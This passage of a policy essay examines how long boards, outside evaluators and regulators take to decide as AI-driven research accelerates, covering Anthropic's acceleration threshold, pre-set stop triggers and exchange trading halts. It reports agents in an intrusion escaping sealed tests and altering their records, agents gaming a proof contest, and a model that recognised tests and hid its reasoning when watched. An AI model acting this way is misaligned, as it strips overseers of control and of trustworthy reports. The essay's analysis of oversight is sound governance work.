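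If the clock had started when the internal team saw the traffic in late May, the five-day deadline would have expired around the end of that month. Lawyers could argue for either date. This creates an awkward incentive, because a company that is slow to understand its own alerts gets a later deadline. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 partly addressed this by also starting the clock when a developer learned enough facts to support a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. That would help less when the facts are split between teams, such as when one has seen the traffic and another is handling the outage.

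Some incidents may not trigger the reporting deadline, because most of SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident requires death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. An intrusion that exposes another company's data could fall outside that definition, even if it reveals a lot about what the models can do.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Outside evaluators publish dates more often than boards do, so their work is easier to time. METR worked on its assessment of the pace of AI progress at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae, and published it on 5 November. The work took 78 days, and METR published the assessment 85 days after starting.

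The whole process took longer. In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company and METR began it "earlier in the year". Presumably they first had to agree what METR could see and what Anthropic could redact. A regulator who planned for 11 weeks would leave out that preparation.

Anthropic kept training models in the meantime. The Indian Express identifies the three recent unreleased models by codename. Model 2 finished training in July, before the review began. Model 3 finished in August–September and Model 4 in September–October, so both very probably finished while METR was working. At the rate of improvement METR found, the 85 days to publication were equivalent to about 160 days of progress at the earlier pace.

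METR's assessment stayed fairly current because Anthropic kept supplying data. A review of a finished document goes out of date faster. Anthropic's August risk report covered the period up to 15 July, and the company published it on 14 August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR reviewed two sections of that report, and its *Updates* page dates the reviews to 20 October and 5 November. By 5 November, 113 days had passed since the end of the reporting period, and Anthropic had trained Models 3 and 4.

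Public decisions also came before the assessment was published. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that on 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. METR was then one month into its work and almost two months from publishing.

Delay can also improve an answer. On 8 May, METR published a review of Anthropic's February argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate and would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because more evidence had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. But some of this evidence existed only because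 people were already using the model, and if it had been dangerous, they might have discovered that by using it too.

Smaller questions take evaluators less time. METR (2026) published its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6 on 12 March, 29 days after the date of the version it reviewed. Two exercises, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, looked for weaknesses in the systems that monitor internal agents and took three weeks each.

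Publishing an assessment can take longer than doing it. The assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) lasted four weeks, from 16 February to 16 March. The report came out in May, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*. METR concluded that AI agents inside the participating companies could plausibly start small operations without permission, but could not make them very hard to shut down. It expected that to change substantially in the coming months, two of which had passed before the public read the warning. The companies may have learned of it earlier, so the delay matters more for regulators than for boards.

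### The European Commission's first 136 days

The European Commission had a much easier start than the Australian government. OpenAI publicly disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July, so the Commission needed no time to notice it. Anthropic disclosed incidents of its own at the end of that month. On 2 August, within two weeks of OpenAI's disclosure, the Commission gained the power under the AI Act to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine the companies that make them.

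By mid-October, about 12 weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to Euronews. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. 4 December was 136 days after OpenAI's disclosure and 206 days after the first trace in OpenAI's timeline.

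The Commission had to understand the law as well as the facts. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers tests inside a company. An authority that acts before settling this kind of question can lose in court, so part of the delay protects the eventual decision from being overturned. This reason for delay applies far less to a company's own board, which doesn't need to prove jurisdiction over the company's machines.

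If the Commission opens a formal investigation, officials will still have to gather evidence, hear the companies and decide whether to issue orders or impose fines. Measuring the Commission's speed from the day it opens the case would leave out at least the first 136 days.

Other authorities acted sooner, but their steps didn't restrict what OpenAI could do. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, a legal demand for information, in the week of 24 August, according to Sabin, about five weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. METR's president gave written testimony on the incident to the US Senate on 30 September, ten weeks after the disclosure.

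### How long each kind of body takes

The durations below cover different parts of a decision, because few organisations publish enough dates for all five stages. The last column multiplies each duration by 1.9, METR's estimate for Anthropic, to give an idea of scale.

| Body | Case | What the dates cover | Duration | Progress at 1.9 times the earlier rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-call staff | OpenAI, 19 July | Alert to first runs stopping | Same day | Less than 2 days |
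| On-call staff | OpenAI, July outage | Outage to rebuilt system | 4 days | 8 days |
| Company safety review | OpenAI, Astra | Assessment to announced restrictions | At most a week | At most 13 days |
| Company safety review | Anthropic, August risk report | End of period covered to publication | 30 days | 57 days |
| Board committee | OpenAI, Hugging Face incident | Disclosure to the technical report on the review it oversaw | 36 days | 68 days |
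| Outside evaluator | METR, Opus 4.6 sabotage report | Version reviewed to published review | 29 days | 55 days |
| Outside evaluator | METR, pace of progress | Start of work to publication | 85 days | 162 days |
| Regulator | Alabama's attorney general | Disclosure to subpoena | About 5 weeks | About 9 weeks |
| Regulator | European Commission | Disclosure to reported plan to investigate | 136 days, unfinished | 258 days |
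| Legislature | California, SB 53 | Introduction to taking effect | About a year | About 1.9 years |
| International body | UN scientific panel | Resolution to first report | About 10 months | About 19 months |

The board row has the weakest evidence. OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee, which oversaw the review of the incident and received regular briefings on the new controls. The 36 days cover that whole review, from disclosure to publication, and the committee may have made its own decisions much sooner. Companies rarely publish when a board received a safety question or when it answered. The 21 days in the example are within the range of the better-documented bodies, but no published board record supports them. A director can replace the figure with an actual one from the company's own minutes.

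California's SB 53 took about nine months to become law. A senator introduced it in January 2025, the governor signed it that September, and it took effect in January 2026. That was fast for a new kind of law, though the governor had vetoed a broader bill in 2024. But a legislature doesn't have to act on each new model. Once a law exists, the relevant delay is how long officials take to use it, and some laws give them emergency powers.

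The UN figure understates how long an international agreement would take, since the panel's mandate allows it to inform policy but not to prescribe it. The General Assembly established the panel by resolution in August 2025, and the panel published its preliminary report the following July (Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, 2026). The United Nations scheduled the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments could discuss the findings, for 6 and 7 July in Geneva. A binding agreement would need negotiation and ratification after that.

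Once the panel existed, it worked much faster, publishing its brief on the Hugging Face incident on 21 September, two months after OpenAI's disclosure. Setting up an institution and getting an answer from it take very different amounts of time, and only the time to get an answer recurs with every question.

Durations further down the table also tend to add to those above them. A regulator usually learns of an incident from the company, so its response time starts only after the company has noticed the incident, understood it and decided to report it. If the board in the example referred its question to an outside evaluator who needed 29 days, and then took 17 days to deliberate on the result, the latency would rise from 28 days to 57. The company could save some of that time by starting the evaluation before the board paper was ready.

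### How people understate latency

The easiest way to get a short decision time is to count from the meeting. The board in the example decides within a day if it counts from the morning of the meeting, within 17 days if it counts from the arrival of the paper, and within 28 if it counts from the test result. At a factor of 1.9, about two days of progress happen during the wait by the first count, 32 by the second and 53 by the third. The models improve by the same amount whichever count the board uses, so the calculation should use the full 28 days.

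Leaving out the time people take to understand a problem changes the measurement even more. OpenAI responded on the same day as the 19 July alert, but 68 days after the first trace in May. The same-day figure is accurate and shows that staff could act quickly once they recognised a serious problem. But a safety lead who used it to plan for the next incident would be assuming that people will recognise that one immediately.

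Quoting the fastest case causes a similar error, because quick decisions tend to be the familiar ones. Staff who have seen a fault many times know what it means and whom to call. They have no established procedure for a sign of a new ability, or of a new way for agents to get around a control, and such signs are the most likely to need a board's attention. The slower cases in a company's records are probably a better guide than the average to how long those decisions take.

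Averages can leave out unfinished cases. Suppose a company's safety team has closed three questions in 10, 20 and 30 days, and two others have been open for 90 and 120 days. The closed questions took 20 days on average. With the open ones included, the median (the middle value) is 30 days and the average is at least 54 days. A list of completed investigations would leave out the European Commission's case, even though it had been open longer than most of the other cases in the table.

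Records can also overstate latency. A board that takes 17 days to decide on a routine request may be able to meet by telephone within hours if told that an agent has escaped. A company should time routine approvals and emergencies separately, because an average of the two would misrepresent both.

Many companies will have too few real emergencies to measure. They can run drills instead, such as sending a test alert and timing the response. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a power to stop AI systems is only a claim until someone has used it or tested it under independent observation. If staff know about a drill in advance, the company can measure how long they take to reach the right people and stop the runs. To also measure how long they take to notice and understand the alert, the company has to run the drill unannounced and make the alert look like all the others.

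## Setting rules and stop authority before the decision is needed

A company that has measured how long its people take to respond can identify the decisions they are too slow to make as they come up. It has to make those decisions earlier, either by approving an action in advance or by setting out how to respond if something goes wrong. Chan and colleagues give governments similar advice. They expect progress during an intelligence explosion to outpace normal policymaking, so officials would have to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence appeared.

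### Sorting decisions by how long people can undo them

Three questions are enough to sort most kinds of decision:

1. Can people undo the action, and what would remain if they did?
2. How long after the action starts does it become impossible to undo? Call this the window.
3. How long does the responsible body take, from the first sign of trouble until its response takes effect?

If the window closes before people could notice trouble and stop the action, the action needs prior approval. If people could stop it in time but an audit would come too late, live supervision is enough, provided the supervisors can stop the action. If the window stays open long enough for people to complete an audit and act on its findings, the company can audit the action afterward.

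Suppose on-call staff need two days to notice and stop a fault, and the company's audits can take 100 days to find one and get it fixed. Then a one-day window calls for prior approval, a 30-day window for live supervision, and a 200-day window for a later audit.

Response time must include the time people take to notice and understand a problem. In the Hugging Face case, that was 68 days, even though the response to the last alert came the same day. A company that planned around the shorter figure would rely on live supervision for many decisions that needed prior approval.

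Decision windows also shrink as research speeds up. If the research groups used to need 40 days to build a successor with a new model's help, they would need only 21 when progress is 1.9 times as fast. A board that takes 21 days to decide would go from a 19-day margin to none. The company therefore has to sort its decisions again whenever the acceleration factor changes much.

The table applies the procedure to five kinds of decision, with rough guesses for the windows. It lists agents' experiments twice, with and without outside access:

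| Decision | What people could not undo | Window | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a large training run | Money and computing time already spent | Weeks | Live supervision with a stop |
| Widening internal use of a model | The model's contributions to code, training data and successors | Days | Prior approval |
| Letting agents run experiments in a sealed environment | Very little | Months | Later audit |
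| Letting agents run experiments with outside access | Damage to other people's systems | Hours | Prior approval of the access, plus an automatic stop |
| Reducing what a monitoring system records | Gaps in the records | None | Prior approval |
| Releasing a model | Published copies, and whatever users have done | None, or hours | Prior approval |

The procedure gives the least demanding arrangement that would work, and a company can choose a more demanding one where waiting does little harm. For example, a large training run takes a long time to plan, so if the board gets the proposal early enough, it can spend its 21 days considering it without delaying the start.

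Widening internal use of a new model may be hard to reverse. The company can withdraw access in an afternoon, but by then the model may have written code that other teams depend on, and a subtle fault in that code could take weeks to find. If the head of research gave the model to a single group and kept that group's code separate, people would have more time to reverse the decision, and live supervision might be enough.

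Nobody can approve thousands of experiments a day one by one, so people have to approve in advance what the agents may do. In a sealed environment, staff can delete the results of a bad experiment and start again. A delay of hours matters more when agents have outside access, since much of the Hugging Face intrusion took only 13 hours.

Any reduction in monitoring should need approval from someone outside the team that wants it. Engineers can restore the old settings in a minute, but they can't recover records that the system never made. Weaker monitoring also lengthens the noticing stage for every other decision, which could move some of them from live supervision to prior approval. Additions to monitoring can usually go ahead and be audited later.

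A company that publishes a model's parameters can never recall the copies. If it instead serves the model from its own computers, it can withdraw the model but cannot undo what users have already done with it. Serving a model this way needs approval beforehand and live supervision afterward.

### Writing a pre-set trigger

Prior approval suits a few large decisions. Everything else depends on people responding to trouble in time, and a pre-set trigger helps by letting them argue about the response before anything has happened. The company in the example might write this one for its sealed tests:

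| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Measure | Connections from a sealed test to an outside address |
| Threshold | One connection that nobody approved beforehand |
| Who verifies | An on-call security engineer from outside the test team has 30 minutes to show that the alert is false |
| Automatic response | Otherwise, software stops every run in that environment and preserves the records |
| Who may restart | The safety lead, after a written explanation of the cause |

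Under this rule, the runs stop after half an hour if the engineer doesn't respond, whether because they are asleep or because they can't work out what the alert means. If OpenAI's first sighting of unauthorised internet use in late May 2026 had triggered a similar rule, the runs would have stopped about 54 days earlier than they did, before anyone understood what the agents were doing.

People still need time to think, but the runs are off while they do it, and the restart rule keeps them off. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI rebuilt the service its agents had been using and wiped their message board, but the agents built a new board within days of the evaluations restarting. A team that is allowed to restart its own runs will probably do so once the system works again, which can be long before anyone knows why it failed.

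The choice of measure matters more than the exact threshold. Software can count outside connections within seconds. If the rule instead relied on "signs of dangerous behaviour", a person would have to interpret each case, which would make it little faster than an ordinary meeting.

### Trading halts and Knight Capital

Stock exchanges have used rules like this for decades. As Rosenbacke and colleagues put it, someone wrote the stop when everyone was calm, so that nobody has to decide it when nobody is. US exchanges have used the following market-wide rules since 2013, based on how far the S&P 500 share index has fallen from the previous day's close:

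| Fall | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 20% | Trading ends for the day | Trading ends for the day |

A separate rule covers individual shares. For most of the day, a large company's shares can't trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading in those shares pauses for five minutes.

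The market-wide rule halted trading on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. Each time, the exchanges already knew what would trigger a halt, how long it would last and how trading would resume.

Knight Capital, a US trading firm, had no comparable stop on its own orders. According to a 2013 order against the firm by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, a technician had failed to copy new software to one of eight servers. When the market opened on 1 August 2012, old code on that server began sending unintended orders. Over 45 minutes, while trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight traded more than 397 million shares. It lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

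Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but nobody had designed those emails as alerts and staff did not generally read them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop any orders. Staff had not yet understood the fault, and they made matters worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked. Stopping all orders would have required much less understanding than repairing the system while it ran.

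A market-wide halt couldn't have saved Knight, because the S&P 500 fell by less than 1% that day, too little to trigger one. A regulator's trigger for the whole AI industry could likewise miss a failure at one company, so it would not replace stops inside each company.

A share price index is a much better basis for a trigger than AI progress because it updates continuously, everyone can see it, and the traders don't calculate it. METR needed eleven weeks and confidential data to estimate the pace of progress at one AI company. AI agents may also interfere with the measurement. The agents in the Hugging Face intrusion, for example, tried to alter records of their work.

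A trading halt also applies to every trader at once, so none falls behind by stopping, whereas a company that halts its own research may fall behind competitors that continue. Fifteen minutes is long enough for a trader to learn something useful, but not for a board that needs 21 days to understand a problem. A halt in AI research would often have to last until people decided what to do, which makes a false alarm far more disruptive.

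### Anthropic's threshold for accelerated progress

Some AI companies have tried to write triggers for the pace of research itself. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, contains a threshold for automated AI research. Under the version in effect since 8 July, Anthropic counts the threshold as met in either of two cases:

1. Its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five.
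2. AI progress accelerates dramatically, for reasons that probably relate to the automation of AI research.

The second case has two conditions. First, Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without much help from AI, and double the fastest such rate it has seen over at least three generations of models. Second, automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

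Doubling here means making two years of ordinary progress in one. In an example from Anthropic, compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, for a ninefold gain, so two years bring an 81-fold gain. If compute still only tripled, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient to reach that gain in one year. Doubling what each researcher gets done would not be nearly enough.

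METR's central estimate of 1.9 is close to the threshold but very uncertain. METR also cautioned, according to Infobae, that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If so, the acceleration could be smaller than 1.9 when compared with the fastest earlier period, as the policy requires. The evidence on the cause is stronger, since METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI.

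Cotra concluded from the report and the policy that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. That reading is reasonable, but the estimate is too uncertain to show whether the true figure is above or below 2. The uncertainty matters less because the word "expect" lets Anthropic meet the threshold on a forecast.

The company did so in November. In a securities filing on 2 November, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its assessment on 5 November. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* reports that by 10 November Anthropic had amended the filing to treat the threshold as met. Anthropic explained in the amended filing that it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

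### What Anthropic must do next, and by when

Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop or slow anything. The policy contains a plan with five parts:

- carry out ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers
- log all critical AI development work, and use AI to search the logs for threats from people and from AI systems
- test systematically how Claude tends to behave, including whether those tests can be trusted
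- make its internal search for ways around its safeguards more effective than its programme of paid outside testers
- publish reports on all of this, with review by at least one independent outside party

The threshold itself sets no completion date for the first four. The firm dates concern reporting:

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Next regular Risk Report | Three to six months after the last one, so by about 14 February 2027 |
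| End of the period it covers | No more than 30 days before publication |
| Report to outside reviewers | Within a week of its going to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Reviewers' public comments | Anthropic asks for them within 30 days of receipt |
| Analysis of an internal model that poses significantly greater risks | Within 30 days of Anthropic's determining that it does |

If Anthropic waited until 14 February, 96 days would have passed since the 10 November filing. At 1.9 times the earlier pace, progress in that time would equal about 182 days at the earlier pace. If the board received the report the same day and the reviewers used all their time, the reviewers' comments would become public 37 days later, bringing the total to about 253 days of progress. The 30-day deadline could produce an analysis much sooner, but it applies to a model that Anthropic already uses internally,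 and the November statement was based on future models.

Anthropic may well move faster than it has to. In the statement ETV Bharat reproduces, Sam McCandlish promised the company's own analysis of its pace and its position under the policy "in the coming weeks", along with new safety and security measures.

Anthropic commits to delaying development in only two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to having one. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the risk is contained, and Anthropic has not yet matched their safety measures. The first situation is unlikely while several companies are racing to automate research, and establishing the second would require far more information than competitors publish. In other cases, Anthropic writes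 that it would "strongly consider" a pause.

Of the five parts of a trigger, the policy is strongest on the measure and the threshold. Its response is mostly safety work and reporting, which could reduce the risk but would not give a slow decision-maker more time. Because the policy has no automatic stop, it doesn't need a restart rule.

### Who can stop the work

A warning is of little use unless it reaches someone with the power to act on it. Frontier's *AI Is Starting to Build Its Successor* (2026) describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind researchers put a hundred AI agents into a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a way to get credit for proofs that proved nothing, and others copied it. Some agents complained about the cheating, and one sent the organisers a technical report with a fix. About half an hour after the first agent's discovery, what remained of the contest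 had collapsed, and the people running it read the complaints only afterwards.

The conference ran in an isolated system, so the organisers could let it fail. It had a monitor, a channel for complaints and records that let people reconstruct events. Of the five stages of decision latency, the agents had completed noticing and much of understanding within half an hour. A better detector would not have helped, because the warning had not reached anyone who could intervene. A rule that froze new credits after, say, three separate complaints about the same flaw might have saved the contest. Cheating agents could abuse such a rule by filing false complaints, but a short freeze would have done far less harm than the collapse.

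Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish the power to stop from the power to recommend, warn or publish. They mention two cases where one person can stop the work without first persuading anyone. In a rocket launch, a "no-go" from any station holds the launch. On Toyota's production lines, any worker can pull a cord to stop the factory, and nobody may punish them for it.

The company in the example could adopt the same asymmetry by letting one on-call person stop the agents and requiring the safety lead or the board to approve a restart. If only the board could order a stop, and an emergency call took six hours to arrange, nearly half of a 13-hour intrusion would pass before the board could act. At the ordinary pace of 17 days from board paper to answer, the stop would come more than two weeks after the intrusion ended.

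At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decisions that follow from a Risk Report, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The board and the Trust have to approve a report beforehand only when Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its systems add little to the risk competitors already create. Because only two people have to agree, they can order a stop quickly, but they would be stopping work they had approved themselves.

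The Trust's power over them is limited. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that, under the share structure in the November filing, the Trust elects a majority of the board, while the chief executive and the other six founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the Trust if employees support them. Electing directors is also a slow way to stop a training run.

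Outsiders have even less power. METR could examine Anthropic's data and publish a warning, but it could not stop the research. Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to test the power to stop, name the person who holds it for each kind of work, state when it took effect and publish figures on its use. They would rather a company honestly report "we have not yet stopped anything" than describe a process. They also warn against judging a company by its number of stops, since a challenge that changes a decision early can make a stop unnecessary.

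OpenAI paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face intrusion. The pause is good evidence that the company's leaders can halt valuable work, but not that one engineer could do so at night, before the cause was clear.

Requiring a court's approval adds another step before a model can be blocked. In October 2026, Politico published an AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in the US Congress. The Next Web reported that the bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials would first have to learn of the danger, gather evidence and persuade a judge. Courts can issue emergency orders within days, and sometimes hours, but even with a fast court, the government might not be able to prove that a risk was imminent until there was little time left to act.

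There are good reasons to involve a court, since a government could misuse the power to block a model, for example to punish a company it disliked, and a mistaken order could be very expensive. But a law could let officials impose a stop immediately and have it lapse after 14 days unless a judge upheld it. The company would still get a hearing, and the research would be paused in the meantime.

### How triggers fail

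A trigger can go off too late because people take months to measure what it depends on. Mowshowitz notes that published estimates of Anthropic's acceleration rose from at least 1.5 to 1.7 and then 1.9 within about six weeks. A trigger based on public models would have missed the last increase, which came from unreleased models. KSL reports that METR found Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration.

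The usual remedy is to set the threshold low enough to allow for the delay. Suppose a company wants to act before its acceleration factor reaches 3, and the factor is rising by 0.1 a month. If measuring takes three months and responding takes one, the factor will rise by 0.4 in the meantime, so the threshold should be 2.6. If the factor is rising by 0.3 a month, the threshold should be 1.8. A threshold based on forecasts, like Anthropic's, can trigger action even earlier, but the company then has to trust the forecast.

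Thresholds that trigger earlier produce more false alarms. Suppose a company runs 10,000 tests a year, and agents try to escape in 10 of them. A monitor that catches 90% of the attempts and wrongly flags 1% of the other tests would raise nine true alarms and about 100 false ones. About 11 in 12 alarms would be false, so staff would soon learn to dismiss them.

The company can make the first response small. If each alarm pauses one test environment for an hour, 100 false alarms a year lose the company 100 hours of testing. The company can then wait for a person to confirm the problem before making a longer or wider stop, provided the environment stays paused until someone has looked. The exchanges' rules also become stricter as the market falls further.

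False alarms about the pace of progress are harder to avoid. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that when reasoning models arrived, which work through a problem in text before answering, three measures of AI capability jumped and then rose two to three times as fast as before. A fourth measure showed no acceleration, so a trigger set at double the earlier pace might or might not have gone off, depending on the measure. Epoch AI associates the change with new training methods and greater use of compute when models answer, not with automated research. Anthropic's condition about the cause should prevent that kind of false alarm, although establishing the cause takes time and leaves more to judgement.

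Some people will act differently when they see a trigger coming. In January 2016, China introduced halts in stock trading for index falls of 5% and 7%, and suspended them after four trading days. The regulator acknowledged that some investors had sold early as the index approached a limit, which made it fall to the limit faster. A research team that expected a pause might rush to start its largest runs. A trigger that also stops runs already in progress would remove much of the reason to hurry.

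Fixing a threshold doesn't remove discretion if people can still choose how to measure whether a model has reached it. In 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began requiring a broader argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. This was reasonable because fixed tests can miss new risks and Anthropic's most accurate tests changed often. But people can more easily adjust a broad argument to reach the conclusion they want. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument about automated research, it found that a supporting staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and the way Anthropic had framed it.

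Estimates of the pace of progress also depend on the method used. METR's estimates for Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different reasonable methods, so anyone who picked the method after seeing the results could put the company above or below 2. To prevent this, the company could choose the index, the comparison period and the method in advance, and have an outsider do the calculation. If a benchmark later became too easy, the outsider could replace it, but only before seeing how the latest models scored on the new one.

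Companies can also change the threshold or the response. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. It dropped that commitment in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argues that if a careful company paused alone, the companies with the weakest protections could set the pace.

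*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence of the change, points out that Anthropic had always been free to revise its policy and had warned that it might. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical essay, asks whether the company had broken promises and benefited from people's reactions to them. Both points have force, because a company can keep the right to change a rule and still lead people to rely on it.

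Anthropic also revised its acceleration threshold in April and July 2026. Since July, the threshold has excluded cases where AI makes progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but the overall pace is constant or slowing. Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and had "proven difficult to operationalize". The change made the threshold harder to meet, but it doesn't look like an attempt to avoid meeting it, because the company declared it met four months later.

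The pressure to weaken such rules will probably grow. Observer reports that Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, and much of it is due whether or not the research pauses. Under the policy, the board can approve a change in consultation with the Trust, and Anthropic may publish the new version on the day it takes effect. A waiting period would make it harder to loosen a rule just as it was about to apply. For example, a company could tighten a trigger immediately but wait 90 days before loosening one, and keep the old rule for any model already in training.

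## Slowing automated research to the pace of review

Rules made in advance help a slow board only with problems that somebody foresaw. For everything else, a company could keep the research slow enough that an ordinary decision still arrives in time. Progress during a wait equals the length of the wait multiplied by the acceleration factor, so a board that knows its own latency can work out the highest factor it can accept:

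permitted acceleration = tolerated progress ÷ decision latency

Suppose the directors in the example would accept 30 days of progress, counted at the earlier rate, between the request and their answer. Their 21 days then allow a factor of 30 ÷ 21, or about 1.4. Other combinations give very different limits:

| Tolerated progress | 7-day latency | 21-day latency | 28-day latency | 90-day latency |
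|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days | 2.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 30 days | 4.3 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| 60 days | 8.6 | 2.9 | 2.1 | 0.7 |

A limit below 1 means that research would have to go more slowly than it did before AI did much of the work. A regulator that needs 90 days to decide would have to demand such a limit if it tolerated only 30 days of progress. Even the board would have a limit of only 1.1 if it counted all 28 days from the first test result.

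METR's central estimate for Anthropic, 1.9, is well above the limit of 1.4, although some of its alternative methods gave figures below the limit. A company at 1.9 would have to slow its progress by a quarter to comply. If it didn't slow down, its board would have to answer within 16 days or accept 40 days of progress instead of 30.

### Who sets the tolerated figure

The 30 days are an assumption, and a board should be able to defend whatever number it uses. Part of that defense can come from testing. A company that keeps its older models can run the same safety review on pairs of them separated by 15, 30 or 60 days of progress, and count how often the later model would have changed the decision. If the decision changed in one of 50 pairs at 30 days and one of five at 60, the board would have a reason to choose 30. The test can't reveal dangers that the review can't detect.

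Deciding how many outdated decisions are acceptable is a value judgement, and the company is badly placed to make it alone because it profits from a higher number while people outside the company bear much of the risk. The company could supply the data and propose a number, and a regulator or another independent body could approve it. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider making continued development depend on input from a broader set of people.

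Whoever chooses the figure should do so before seeing how fast the research is going. Otherwise the company will be tempted to decide that its current pace is tolerable. Rosenbacke and colleagues make a similar point about medical trials, where researchers write down in advance what would count as success.

Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024) suggested a global limit that would keep technology and the economy from growing more than five times as fast as in 2023. At that limit, the board's 21 days would contain 105 days of progress at the 2023 pace. Forethought offered the number as an illustration and did not base it on how long people take to decide.

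### Four ways to slow the work

A limit of 1.4 doesn't slow anything until someone can measure the research and hold it back. The main options differ in what people would have to measure:

| Means | What people measure | Who could enforce it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold point between model generations | Whether the review of the last model is complete | Board or regulator | Improvements that don't count as a new model |
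| Limit on capability gains | Test scores over a fixed period | Regulator, using outside evaluators | Late or understated scores |
| Limit on research compute | Chip-hours used by agents and experiments | Regulator and data centre operators | Relabelled work and more efficient software |
| Full pause | Whether frontier training and research are running | Governments | Countries that don't join |

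A **hold point** is a step that may not begin until a specified review is complete. The closest equivalent in current proposals is a waiting period. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists a speed limit on self-improvement among five principles for US legislation. The limit would require a company to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future frontier models. Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması* adds that a competent agency could extend the wait considerably.

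Anthropic has started its own trial with a 14-day wait that exempts safety work, according to NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026). Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate* reports that the company has also delayed the internal deployment of a new model. This delay is very close to the choice the board faces in the example.

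A 14-day waiting period would end a week before that board answered. A wait of 60 or 90 days would give the board plenty of time, but the older models would keep working. At a factor of 1.9, the research would make 114 days of progress in 60 days and 171 in 90. The waiting period would still be valuable because it would stop a model that nobody has studied from helping to build its successor, but it would not bring the research under a limit of 1.4.

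A fixed wait also ends whether or not anyone has understood the model. Rodriguez (2026) recounts in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI's Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and the company released it anyway. A true hold point would have blocked the release because the review was inconclusive. Such a rule gives a company a strong reason to define the review so that it always reaches a conclusion.

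A company could also get around a hold point by improving a model in many small steps, none large enough to count as a new generation. If the rule covered only research work, the company could train the successor on text that the new model wrote. The exemption for safety work is also hard to police, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably usually makes it a better research assistant.

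**Limits on capability gains.** Chan and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider limiting how much capabilities can increase within a given period. This is the closest match to the formula, because it restricts progress itself. But progress comes in jumps. At a limit of about 1.4, a company may make about 129 days of progress in 90 days. If one training run produced 200 days of progress at once, it would use up 140 days of the company's allowance. If the company had already waited 90 days, it would have to keep the model out of its research for another 50.

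Enforcement would depend on tests that nobody can run until the model exists. A company that wanted a low score could test the model with too little time or the wrong tools, and a model that recognises tests might do badly on them even if the company tested it properly.

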